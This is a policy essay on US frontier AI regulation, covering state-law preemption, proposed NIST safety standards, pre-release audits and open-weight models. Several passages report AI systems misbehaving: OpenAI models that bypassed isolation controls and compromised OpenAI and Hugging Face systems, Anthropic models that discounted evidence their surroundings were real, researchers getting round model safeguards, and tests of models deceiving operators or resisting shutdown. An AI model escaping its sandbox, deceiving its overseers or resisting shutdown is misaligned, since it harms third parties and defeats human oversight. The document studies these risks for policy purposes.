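Londoño cites the country's experience with other digital technologies as evidence, and data privacy is the obvious example. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and well over a dozen states followed, but Congress has never passed a general privacy law. *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information* (Huddleston, 2025) groups state privacy laws with state rules on AI and online speech in response to federal officials' question about which state laws harm the national economy.

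The best-known cost estimate comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation. In 2022 it estimated that if all 50 states had privacy laws, laws from outside their own state could cost businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over a decade. The figure is a projection rather than a total of actual spending, and not all 50 states have passed such laws.

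Estimates of this kind usually start from an assumed cost per company. For example, a 2019 assessment for California's attorney general estimated that complying with the state's privacy law would initially cost about $55 billion. Its economists assumed a cost of $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees and up to $2 million for one with more than 500, then multiplied by the number of businesses they expected the law to cover. A modest error in the assumed cost for small businesses changes the total by billions of dollars. ITIF also counts indirect losses, such as less effective advertising.

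A larger problem is that the ITIF figure combines the cost of having different laws with the cost of having privacy laws at all. In 2019 ITIF estimated that a single federal law modeled on the strict European or Californian rules would cost about $122 billion a year, while a narrower federal law would cost about $6 billion. The 2019 and 2022 figures measure different things, so the difference between them is meaningless. But by ITIF's estimates, uniformity saves little if the uniform law is strict, and nearly all of the saving comes from making the law lighter. The estimates fairly support an argument for lighter rules, but they are weak evidence that replacing several moderate laws with one moderate law would save much.

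Frontier AI laws also differ from privacy laws in affecting far fewer companies. Privacy laws cover a vast number of ordinary businesses, many of them small, while the three frontier laws cover only developers that can afford an enormous training run and place their heaviest duties on those with large revenues. The patchwork argument is more convincing for state laws on hiring software or chatbots, which could affect any employer or small startup. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics argues more broadly in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) that a patchwork "threatens to impose substantial costs" while failing to protect consumers. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* is equally sweeping in the other direction, saying that the complaint "rings hollow" given what other consumer industries put up with. Neither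 estimates the cost for frontier developers.

### Convergence among the states

The states have mostly copied one another. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, write that California's SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois laws, and New York amended its act in 2026 to align it more closely with California's. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, the European Union's code of practice and Anthropic's proposed framework. Four duties recurred: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing each model's risks, and reducing them.

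Stricter requirements have tended not to become law. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that requirement. Legislators in California and New York also added mandatory outside evaluations to their bills but later removed them. As a result, the laws that passed require roughly what leading companies were already doing, which is one reason to expect them to cost little.

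Some conservatives like the result. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

State laws have been converging, but nothing obliges the next state to follow them. Illinois kept the mandatory audit that California and New York had dropped, and Michigan's pending bill also includes one. CSIS also warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. A defender of preemption can argue that three similar laws are tolerable but fifteen slightly different ones would not be. That is a forecast, and the record so far supports it only modestly.

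Similarity also makes a federal law easier to accept. If Congress enacted roughly what the three states already require, their residents would lose little protection, though the companies would also gain little relief.

### Whether states should wait for Congress

Supporters of state laws object most strongly to preemption that comes before a federal standard exists. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* objected that the 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from acting even if AI caused measurable harm and Congress had set no standards. The Institute for Law & AI considered the moratorium unprecedented in both its scope and its lack of a replacement federal policy. The institute compared dividing state and federal authority this early to furnishing an office building before anyone has drawn the blueprints.

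Freezing state laws before passing a federal standard would also give the companies less reason to support one, because they would already have what they want. State laws that remain in force give them a reason to negotiate.

States also produce evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave the public exposed. California's law responds by collecting information from developers, which Congress could use. Cato's scholars stress how little anyone knows about where AI is headed, so this argument ought to appeal to them, since that uncertainty is some reason to let several states try different rules.

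The strongest counterargument, made in OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, is that states should not have to manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because the rules cover it, but the argument is sound for testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon. It is much weaker for a duty to publish a safety plan, which an ordinary state agency can enforce.

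### Federalism and its libertarian critics

Libertarians usually favor leaving power with the states. Competition among states is meant to discipline government, because people and businesses can leave a badly governed state for a better one. Libertarians support preemption because a law that applies to anyone who sells into a state weakens that discipline. A developer could move its offices from San Francisco to Texas and still have to follow California's rules to serve Californians. Frazier, in testimony to Congress, called such laws "parochial, unneighborly" because a state that passes one imposes part of the cost on people who cannot vote against it.

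Cato would leave general laws to the states and have Congress set the rules written specifically for AI models. When the White House published its proposals in March 2026, Frazier welcomed them in a Cato Institute statement, saying they would let states keep enforcing existing laws that protect children and communities. Frazier also wrote that the founders designed the constitutional system so that Americans would "all sink or swim together".

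That position is coherent, but it accepts a risk that libertarians usually take seriously. Developers can avoid a bad state law by giving up one market, but a bad federal law that bars stricter state rules would apply in every state. Preemption would also strengthen the kind of federal release authority that Londoño fears, because no state could correct its mistakes with a stricter rule. Cato's preference for a national law therefore depends on Congress writing a light one. A libertarian might sensibly prefer three state transparency laws to Cantwell's audit rule with preemption.

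### The preemption clauses in the two House bills

Jay Obernolte's two House proposals contain very different preemption clauses. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would bar states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. It would spare generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, such as negligence lawsuits, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could also still regulate what happens after a company releases a model. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most, but sees difficulty in separating development from what happens after release. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive. If the same law required a company to retrain the chatbot before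 release, a court would have to decide whether it regulates development.

The FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, identifies as H.R. 9925, takes a different approach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that its preemption covers three specific functions instead of everything on the development side. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas:

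- disclosure about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification
- incident reporting

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause limits preemption to the functions that the act takes over, and it targets the three state frontier laws. States would lose the power to write their own rules on those functions, but they would keep general laws, rules on how people and businesses use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own AI purchases. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

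The U.S. House of Representatives text sets no expiry date for this clause, and its use of the word "new" is ambiguous. A court might read "new" to mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act takes effect, in which case SB 53 would survive. Or it might read the word to mean obligations beyond the federal ones, which would let a state enforce an identical rule. The sponsors' summary suggests that they intend to displace the existing laws, but a judge who reads only the text could disagree.

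The narrower list leaves another gap. If a state revived the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, the June draft would block it for three years, because the requirement regulates how a developer builds a model. The requirement might survive under the FRONTIER Act, because a duty to build in an off switch is not obviously disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Neither bill fully meets Londoño's test, since the June draft unifies more of the law but expires, and the FRONTIER Act is permanent but leaves states free to adopt other kinds of rules.

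Both bills would also leave most state laws on the use of AI in place, although a patchwork of those laws would affect far more businesses. They would mainly displace the three frontier laws, which cover few companies and are already similar. Congress may have good reasons for that choice, such as national security, but it would not save most American businesses much in compliance costs.

### The bargaining position after the midterms

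Preemption failed twice in Congress in 2025, which limits the deals that are possible. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the budget bill. In December, Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill and gave up. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill was not the best place for it. Reason named Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley among the opponents, and doubted that preemption on its own could get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Trump could threaten the states with his December executive order, but he could not use it to repeal their laws.

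The November 2026 elections gave Democrats more control over whether Congress preempts state AI laws. In March, AI & Tech Brief calculated that Republicans would need at least seven Senate Democrats to pass a national framework. From January, Cantwell, as the likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, would decide which AI bills it takes up, so Republicans who want preemption would need her agreement. Preemption may be no easier to pass in the House, where Democratic leaders will soon set the agenda. The newsletter had reported strong skepticism among them about the White House's proposals.

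Democrats still cannot legislate alone, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses and so requires many Republican votes. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies.

In advice to the new Congress on November 13, Londoño treated the threat of a veto as an opening for a light-touch law that still addresses the core concerns. Londoño is probably right that a strict bill would fail, but may overestimate how much the veto helps Cato's side. If Trump vetoes a bill, the state laws stay in force and more states can pass their own, which Londoño calls costly and self-defeating. Democrats who are content with the state laws can wait. Companies that want a single rulebook cannot get one without Democratic votes, so they may press the White House to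 accept more regulation in exchange.

Cantwell also has reasons to make a deal. States cannot easily supply the classified testing that she wants from federal agencies, and her rule that a model must pass an audit before release goes beyond anything in the three state laws. The obvious trade is preemption in return for federal standards, and the two House bills show that members of both parties can already agree on published safety frameworks, incident reports and some outside verification. The president would be hardest to persuade on the power to hold back a model that fails its audit. If Cantwell had to give up that power, she would be exchanging the state laws for a similar federal law, and she might reasonably prefer to keep the state laws.

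## Mandatory federal safety standards

If Cantwell does trade preemption for federal standards, the value of the trade will depend on what the standards contain. The Senate Commerce Committee's outline calls for measurable, risk-based standards from NIST. Measurable standards let two testers examine the same model and reach the same answer, and risk-based standards require more of a developer as the danger grows.

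A mandatory safety standard needs a hazard, a test for it, a threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, and the safeguards required once a model reaches that threshold. In a hypothetical example, the hazard might be a model that helps amateurs break into hospital networks. Testers could give the model 50 practice networks, and NIST could set the threshold at ten successful break-ins. The developer of a model that reached ten would have to check users' identities, watch for suspicious requests and guard the weights against theft. Cantwell has named the hazards and left the tests, thresholds and safeguards to NIST.

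### What NIST would have to measure

Some of the risks on Cantwell's list are much easier to measure than others.

| Risk | What testers could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Whether the model breaks into practice networks without help | Real networks have defenders and flaws that practice ones lack |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | How much further people get on a planning task with the model than without it | Nobody can carry the test through to a working weapon |
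| Loss of human control | Whether the model deceives its operators or resists shutdown in staged situations | The model may recognize the test and behave better than usual |
| Automated improvement | How much AI research the model completes on its own | No agreed amount marks the point of danger |
| Agents escaping test environments | Whether the model gets out of a sealed system | The test can cause the accident it is meant to study |

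Cyberattacks are the easiest risk to test for because a break-in either succeeds or fails. Loss of control is harder because testers have to predict what a model will do when nobody is checking, not just what it can do. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wrote in an opinion piece from his office that the obscurity of neural networks limits what testing can achieve, and that the labs themselves cannot predict or explain every outcome.

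Cantwell wants heightened review for the more dangerous models, but NIST cannot know which models are more dangerous until someone tests them. Every covered model would therefore need at least initial testing.

The last row of the table describes a 2026 incident that OpenAI recounts in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. For an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The models bypassed their isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that the whole industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards.

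Londoño discussed the OpenAI incident and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta in August in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026). Londoño opposed a pause but wrote that the potential for loss of control "should be taken seriously, especially at the testing stages", and that evaluators should use the OpenAI incident to adapt their standards. Londoño blamed the Anthropic and Meta incidents on human error, because testers had accidentally given the models internet access. In September, however, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged its own models' behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

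A standard could help under either explanation. If the testers made a mistake, NIST could require developers to confirm that a test system has no outside connection before testing starts, which takes no advanced science. If the models' behavior was also a problem, developers need better tests of how models act when there are signs that their actions have real consequences, and those tests will take longer to write.

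### From voluntary guidance to binding rules

NIST's main voluntary guidance document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency wrote with the private sector. The Cato Institute calls it a significant "soft law" tool, meaning that companies follow it as good practice although it is not enforceable.

The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952), a February 2026 bill from Senators Cantwell and Todd Young, would keep the standards voluntary. According to Young's office, CAISI would work with companies and federal agencies on guidelines, performance benchmarks, evaluations and standards for documenting AI systems. NIST, the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and private partners would run the bill's testbeds. An earlier version, which Cantwell introduced while she chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, authorized the U.S. AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called,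 according to the committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*.

Binding standards would change how NIST works. An agency that writes a binding rule generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the serious ones and defend the result in court, while NIST can revise voluntary guidance much faster. CAISI has no power of its own to punish the developers that let it test their models. If its findings could stop a release, those developers' lawyers might advise them to share less with it.

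Congress could ease that problem by giving the two jobs to different officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would hold the rulemaking power (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes a regime in which a designated government entity licenses frontier models based on audits, which rely on standards from a neutral technical agency such as NIST. Cantwell has left enforcement open, so she could adopt either arrangement.

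Cantwell would also need to find money for mandatory standards. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), in its answers to common questions about the Great American AI Act, puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million a year. The draft act would raise it to $100 million and let the center pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale allows, even though its standards would stay voluntary. Setting and regularly updating binding standards for five kinds of catastrophic risk would probably cost at least as much.

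NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework became binding on part of the government in stages. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that it began as voluntary guidance for private companies that run infrastructure. A 2014 law established NIST's role in overseeing the framework but kept it voluntary. Later, the inspectors general who audit federal agencies' security each year organized their measures around the framework's five functions. Agencies then had to answer for how they measured up, but private companies could still ignore the framework. Cantwell would skip the voluntary stage for frontier developers, which makes sense only if the danger is too near to wait until NIST's tests have been shown to work.

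### Cato's view of federal standards

Cato's writing on similar proposals in 2026 supports federal expertise and public criteria, but opposes detailed requirements that a model must meet before release.

In its primer on the Great American AI Act, the Cato Institute calls giving the government technical expertise through CAISI a logical step, and it expects CAISI to become central to voluntary cooperation with industry. It also praises the draft for avoiding "overly prescriptive pre-release vetting regimes". Under the draft, each large developer writes and publishes its own plan for handling catastrophic risk, and regulators can punish a developer that fails to disclose, fails to report or lies. Cato likes this because companies remain free to build models with some potential for harm as long as they plan for the risk. If something goes wrong, the documents help regulators judge whether the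 company was negligent.

However, the same primer criticized the government's treatment of Anthropic in June for lacking "a clearly pre-set checklist of requirements" that would assure a company it may distribute its model. Londoño rejects the FDA's process for AI but wrote in July that it has the merit of tying decisions to specific risks instead of broad concerns about capacity or computing power. A published NIST standard with measurable thresholds would address both complaints fairly well.

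Whether Cato could accept such a standard depends on what happens to a company that does not meet it. Cantwell wants to make completing a checklist a condition of release. The checklist could instead be a safe harbor, which would protect companies that complete it and let others release at their own risk. A safe harbor fits Cato's preference for voluntary cooperation much better. In the Washington Examiner, Londoño pointed to NIST's guidelines and CAISI's agreements with developers as a path to meaningful guardrails without a licensing system.

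### Immature measurement

The main objection to binding standards is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well, so a law could lock in today's poor methods. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the FRONTIER Act because it avoids "baking detailed technical standards into law". The bill licenses outside organizations to assess whether a very large developer's own framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk.

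Simple statistics support the objection. Suppose a model refuses all 300 test requests for help with a weapon. If *n* independent attempts produce no failures, testers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, which here is 1%. If malicious users then make 10,000 attempts, up to 100 could be expected to succeed. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 300,000 refusals in a row. Even that result would apply only to requests like those tested, and attackers keep inventing new ones. Compliance with a rule requiring 300 refusals could be measured, but the rule could soon provide almost no protection.

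Cantwell's plan is less exposed to this problem than a statute full of technical detail would be. Congress would tell NIST which risks to cover, and NIST would write the tests and update them regularly. But "regularly" could mean every six months or every six years. The FRONTIER Act gives its under secretary 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and a developer can release several models in that time.

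*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as organizations, so the law would not need a threshold to decide which models it covers. It would still need standards that define what a responsible developer does.

Supporters of common standards reply that each company now uses its own immature standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The three state frontier laws require developers to publish their thresholds but set none, so they leave that largely unchanged. The document proposes a common hazard scale, similar to the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health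 agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each one. They would also test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

Letting each company set its own threshold causes problems even when every company acts in good faith. For example, two developers' models might get the same score on a test of biological weapons risk. One developer considers the score dangerous and spends two months on safeguards, while the other, whose threshold is slightly higher, releases its model immediately. The more cautious developer loses business, and customers cannot judge either company's claim of safety. A common threshold would fix this even if NIST set it somewhat arbitrarily, just as a speed limit is useful without proof that 65 miles per hour is exactly right.

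Biosafety levels draw on long experience with particular microbes, while experience with AI agents that break out of their test systems goes back only months. A hazard scale that agencies wrote in six months would need frequent correction.

Immature measurement is a good reason to avoid fixed numerical pass marks for now, at least for loss of control and automated improvement, but it does not justify avoiding requirements that do not depend on a score, such as isolating test systems and protecting weights from theft. NIST could also require every developer to run the same tests and report the results in the same form, without yet attaching consequences to them. Researchers could then compare results across companies, which would help the measurements mature.

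*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, similarly recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate competently later. This works if the need for rules becomes clear while there is still time to write them. It probably would with a gradual increase in cyberattacks, but with a model that escapes human control, there might be no clear evidence until the disaster happens.

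### Open-source models

Cantwell's specialized standards for open-source models are meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse and give developers the clear guidance they need to accelerate US leadership in open-source AI.

Open-weight models need separate treatment because a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can look for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. An open model runs on its users' computers, so the developer does not see their requests, and a skilled user can retrain a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable and Mythos before it shut them down in June, people could have kept running their own copies, and neither Anthropic nor the government could have deleted them all. In *The Open Weight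 Dilemma*, a talk on AI policy, a cybersecurity researcher describes trying to explain to the European Commission that it cannot regulate a downloadable file like a cloud service.

A standard for open models would therefore have to apply almost entirely before release. NIST could require developers to test a copy with its safeguards removed, since a malicious user would run that version. It could also ask them to leave dangerous material out of the training data, or to give trusted testers access first. But if the copy without safeguards still crossed the danger threshold, the standard would have to either forbid publication or allow it despite the risk. Cantwell's two aims would then conflict, and her outline does not indicate which should take priority.

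Cato is wary of any step toward mandatory standards. The House draft would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report on whether open-source models need more protections. Cato found the study harmless on its face but worried that it could signal a willingness to regulate. In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, Huddleston (2026) argued in November that policies preventing the development of competitive open-source models in the United States would make the American AI industry less competitive globally.

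R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that GLM 5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. An American standard cannot stop people abroad from downloading such a model. If one is already available, forbidding an American company to publish an equally capable model takes customers from the company and prevents little misuse. If the American model is clearly more dangerous than anything available, the ban delays the added danger until another developer releases a comparable model. NIST could therefore base its standard on how much danger a new model adds to what people can already download.

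Supporters also argue that open models improve security. According to a letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, while reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. *Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, reports a similar view of ordinary software, where security experts generally agree that publishing security tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

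Comparing open-weight models with open-source software is reasonable for cyberattacks, because a defender who finds a flaw can repair it. The comparison fails for biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body in a similar way. Weights are also much harder to inspect. A programmer can read open-source code line by line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) concludes from the history of open-source software that open-weight models are no panacea for innovation or accountability.

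Londoño's August argument that defenders need frontier models does not require open weights either. A developer can give defenders early access to a closed model, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing, which Cato's primer called a good idea with few downsides. Small organizations outside such programs would still benefit from open models, especially if they cannot afford to keep paying for closed ones.

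The secrecy that smaller labs complained about also affects open-source developers. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that the White House had largely left these developers out of the preview of its unpublished testing framework. They too would gain from a public NIST standard, as long as it does not amount to a ban.

### Where the two positions are compatible

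Cantwell and Cato could agree on much of a NIST statute, since both want public criteria for significant risks and more technical expertise in government. Londoño's call to adapt evaluation standards after the OpenAI incident also resembles Cantwell's demand for regular updates. Cato's greatest concern about the House draft was that most of its governance structure would expire after three years. A permanent law with standards that NIST can revise would answer that concern.

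Cato and Cantwell could agree on voluntary guidance for open-source models and on shared tests that developers run before publishing weights. Both might accept the recommendation in the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* to manage the risks of increasingly capable models based on evidence instead of treating openness as the problem. They would disagree if NIST found a model too dangerous to publish.

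The same is true of closed models. If NIST's standard were a safe harbor, Cato would get the predictable checklist it wants, and the government could not surprise a company that had completed it. But a developer could still release a model that had failed every test, which Cantwell wrote her framework to prevent.

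## Testing and an audit before release

Cantwell's audit rule, the most restrictive part of her framework, would forbid such a release. Developers now decide when a model is ready, subject to any private requests from the White House. The rule would require someone outside the company to agree that the model is ready.

Three weeks before Cantwell published her plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to Senate leaders that audits of AI models "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". The groups also wanted developers and outsiders to examine models more closely before deployment.

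### From standard to release

Suppose a company has trained a model that is strong in both biology and computer security. Cantwell's process would have five steps:

1. NIST publishes standards that set out the dangers to test for and the safeguards each one requires.
2. Government and independent experts test the model.
3. An independent auditor checks the results and the company's safeguards against the standards.
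4. If the model complies, the company may release it.
5. The experts keep testing it after release, and NIST updates the standards as AI changes.

A test measures what a model does, and an audit checks whether the evidence meets the standards. One organization could do both, but it would be judging its own tests.

The committee aide who spoke to Roll Call said, for example, that testing a model's ability to design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise. Third-party testers, the aide said, might have the expertise to find out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments. This division makes sense, because judging a model's advice on nuclear weapons may require classified knowledge, while private research groups already specialize in studying AI deception.

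Cantwell has criticized letting developers certify their own models. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told her at the hearing on telecommunications networks that no other field answers massive safety concerns with paperwork. That is an exaggeration, since federal regulators let aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying planes. But two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, badly damaged confidence in that arrangement.

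The audit rule has a gap because it applies only to release. At the same hearing, Cantwell cited the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. That happened during the company's internal testing, so an audit before release would have come too late. NIST's standards are also supposed to cover development, so they could require earlier precautions, but no auditor would have to confirm those precautions before a company started using a model internally.

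### Unspecified details

Cantwell's outline leaves several practical questions to the eventual bill:

- Who accredits the auditors, and who can remove a bad one?
- How long may an audit take, and may the developer release the model if the auditor misses the deadline?
- Can a developer appeal, and to whom?
- Does a preview for twenty customers count as a release, and does an update to an existing model need a new audit?
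- What happens if a model passes its audit but fails a later test?

Appeals would matter even if the auditors were good. Suppose they examine 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. They catch 16 of the dangerous models and wrongly fail 98, or 10%, of the 980 safe ones. About 86% of the 114 models they hold back would then be safe. The rule might still be worthwhile if the other 16 could cause catastrophes, but most of the developers whose models failed would deserve a second review.

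### Cato's view of pre-release approval

Cato's writing on similar rules in 2026 suggests that it would oppose this one. In a July post, Londoño called FDA-style approval undesirable, and Cato's primer praised a House draft for avoiding prescriptive vetting before release. But on October 13, four days after replying to Cantwell, Londoño welcomed the companies' Joint Commitment, which centers on independent audits. Cato evidently objects to giving someone the power to forbid a release, rather than to audits.

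Cantwell's plan somewhat reduces the risks of capture and political pressure that Londoño raised in July, because NIST would write the criteria and someone else could apply them. An official who wanted to punish a company would have to change a public standard or pressure an auditor. But an official who controls accreditation can threaten an auditor's livelihood.

Capture by the companies could be the larger problem. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that fails too many models may lose customers. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. Congress could have NIST assign auditors and charge developers a standard fee, but that would give the government more of the influence Londoño distrusts.

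### Delay

The federal government's voluntary process gives some idea of how long a review might take. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the June order lets the government spend up to 30 days assessing a model before the developer shares it with trusted partners, down from 90 days in the original proposal. The public may wait longer, because a public release typically follows the partner phase.

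If every new model reached the public 30 days late, users would stay about a month behind. The gap would grow with each release only if the delay also slowed work on the next model, and Cantwell's rule would let developers keep using an unaudited model in their own research. One disadvantage is that the companies would have better models than anyone else for longer.

Auditors could also start before training ends, by examining the company's security and its plans for testing. A deadline for the audit would help too, but Congress would have to decide whether a developer could release its model if the auditor missed the deadline. Allowing release would lead to unaudited models whenever auditors were in short supply, while forbidding it would leave the deadline with little effect.

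Waiting for an audit could be dangerous for anyone who needs a new model to find flaws in their software, since attackers may already have a similar one. Congress could let trusted defenders use a model during its audit. It could also require an audit without requiring the model to pass, so that the developer could release it after publishing an unfavorable result. Cato would probably find that version easier to accept, though it would not stop a reckless company from releasing a model that failed.

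### Too few auditors

The number of auditors the rule requires depends heavily on what counts as a new model. In a hypothetical example, seven developers each release four covered models a year, and each audit takes ten specialists six weeks. The 28 audits would take 1,680 weeks of work, or about 37 specialists working 45 weeks a year. If significant updates also needed audits, bringing each developer's total to 20 a year, the audits would require about 187 specialists.

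Even 37 could be hard to find. They would need expertise in biology, computer security and AI behavior, and they could have no financial ties to AI developers, which employ many of the people with that expertise. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls. With that much demand, American auditors may have many other offers.

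More staff would not improve the tests. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) warns that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. An auditor with only weak tests can honestly confirm that a dangerous model meets the standard. But a shortage of auditors is a stronger argument for phasing in the rule than for abandoning it, since few people will train for a profession without guaranteed customers. Congress could start with the models that show the most dangerous capabilities and widen the requirement as the number of auditors grows.

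A shortage of auditors could also favor incumbents. A large developer can book auditors a year ahead and keep staff to answer their questions, while a startup might wait months for an appointment and run out of money. Auditing companies in the order they apply, and charging fees that rise with revenue, would reduce this advantage but not remove it, because a delay hurts a company with one product more than a company with ten.

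### Free speech and prior restraint

A prior restraint is an official order that stops someone from speaking or publishing before a court has found the speech unlawful. American courts rarely allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would harm national security.

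Requiring an audit before release resembles a prior restraint if releasing a model is a form of speech. A federal appeals court gave that view some support in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, when it held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are harder to classify because people can hardly read them. A developer could still argue that it expresses views through the answers it trains a model to give.

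The best reply is that the government may regulate what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A test of whether an agent escapes from a sealed computer is also about function. The argument is weaker for a test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen, since the danger lies in the words, and it would fail for a standard that covered a model's political opinions.

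In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films before they could be shown. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a court. If courts applied this test to AI models, an audit rule with no deadline and no appeal would probably fail. A bill could provide both a deadline and an appeal, and would probably be better for it even if models turned out not to be speech.

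### A private regulator modeled on FINRA

Some industry leaders would have a private body test models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who proposed a US-led standards body similar to FINRA. By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

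Frazier gave the idea a "constitutional yellow light" in a September 10 post, meaning it could proceed with caution. Court decisions on private regulators support that caution. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised law because the industry's boards now answered to a government commission. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. The court found that the firm was likely to win its argument that Congress cannot give a private body such unchecked power.

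A private AI body that could block a model by itself would have a similar problem. If a federal agency had to review each refusal before it took effect, a developer could either release the model during the review, which would defeat the purpose of the refusal, or wait even longer. Cantwell's plan does not require a self-regulator, but it would raise the same problem if a private auditor's refusal were legally final.

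Courts have also generally declined to treat FINRA as part of the government, so the First Amendment does not restrict it the way it restricts an agency. If a private AI body rejected a model because of the opinions in its output, the developer might have no constitutional claim. Congress could write the missing protections into the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports strong regulation, objects to private regulators for a different reason, insisting that private assurers can never substitute for government authority.

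One of Frazier's two grounds for new governance is regulatory uncertainty that holds back development. This ground fits the summer of 2026 well, because a developer could not know what would make the government object to a model.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

No statute set criteria for the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models that Anthropic shut down in June 2026 because of export controls. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls in a letter to Anthropic, and they covered even its foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the national security concern. Public access to Fable 5 returned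 on June 30.

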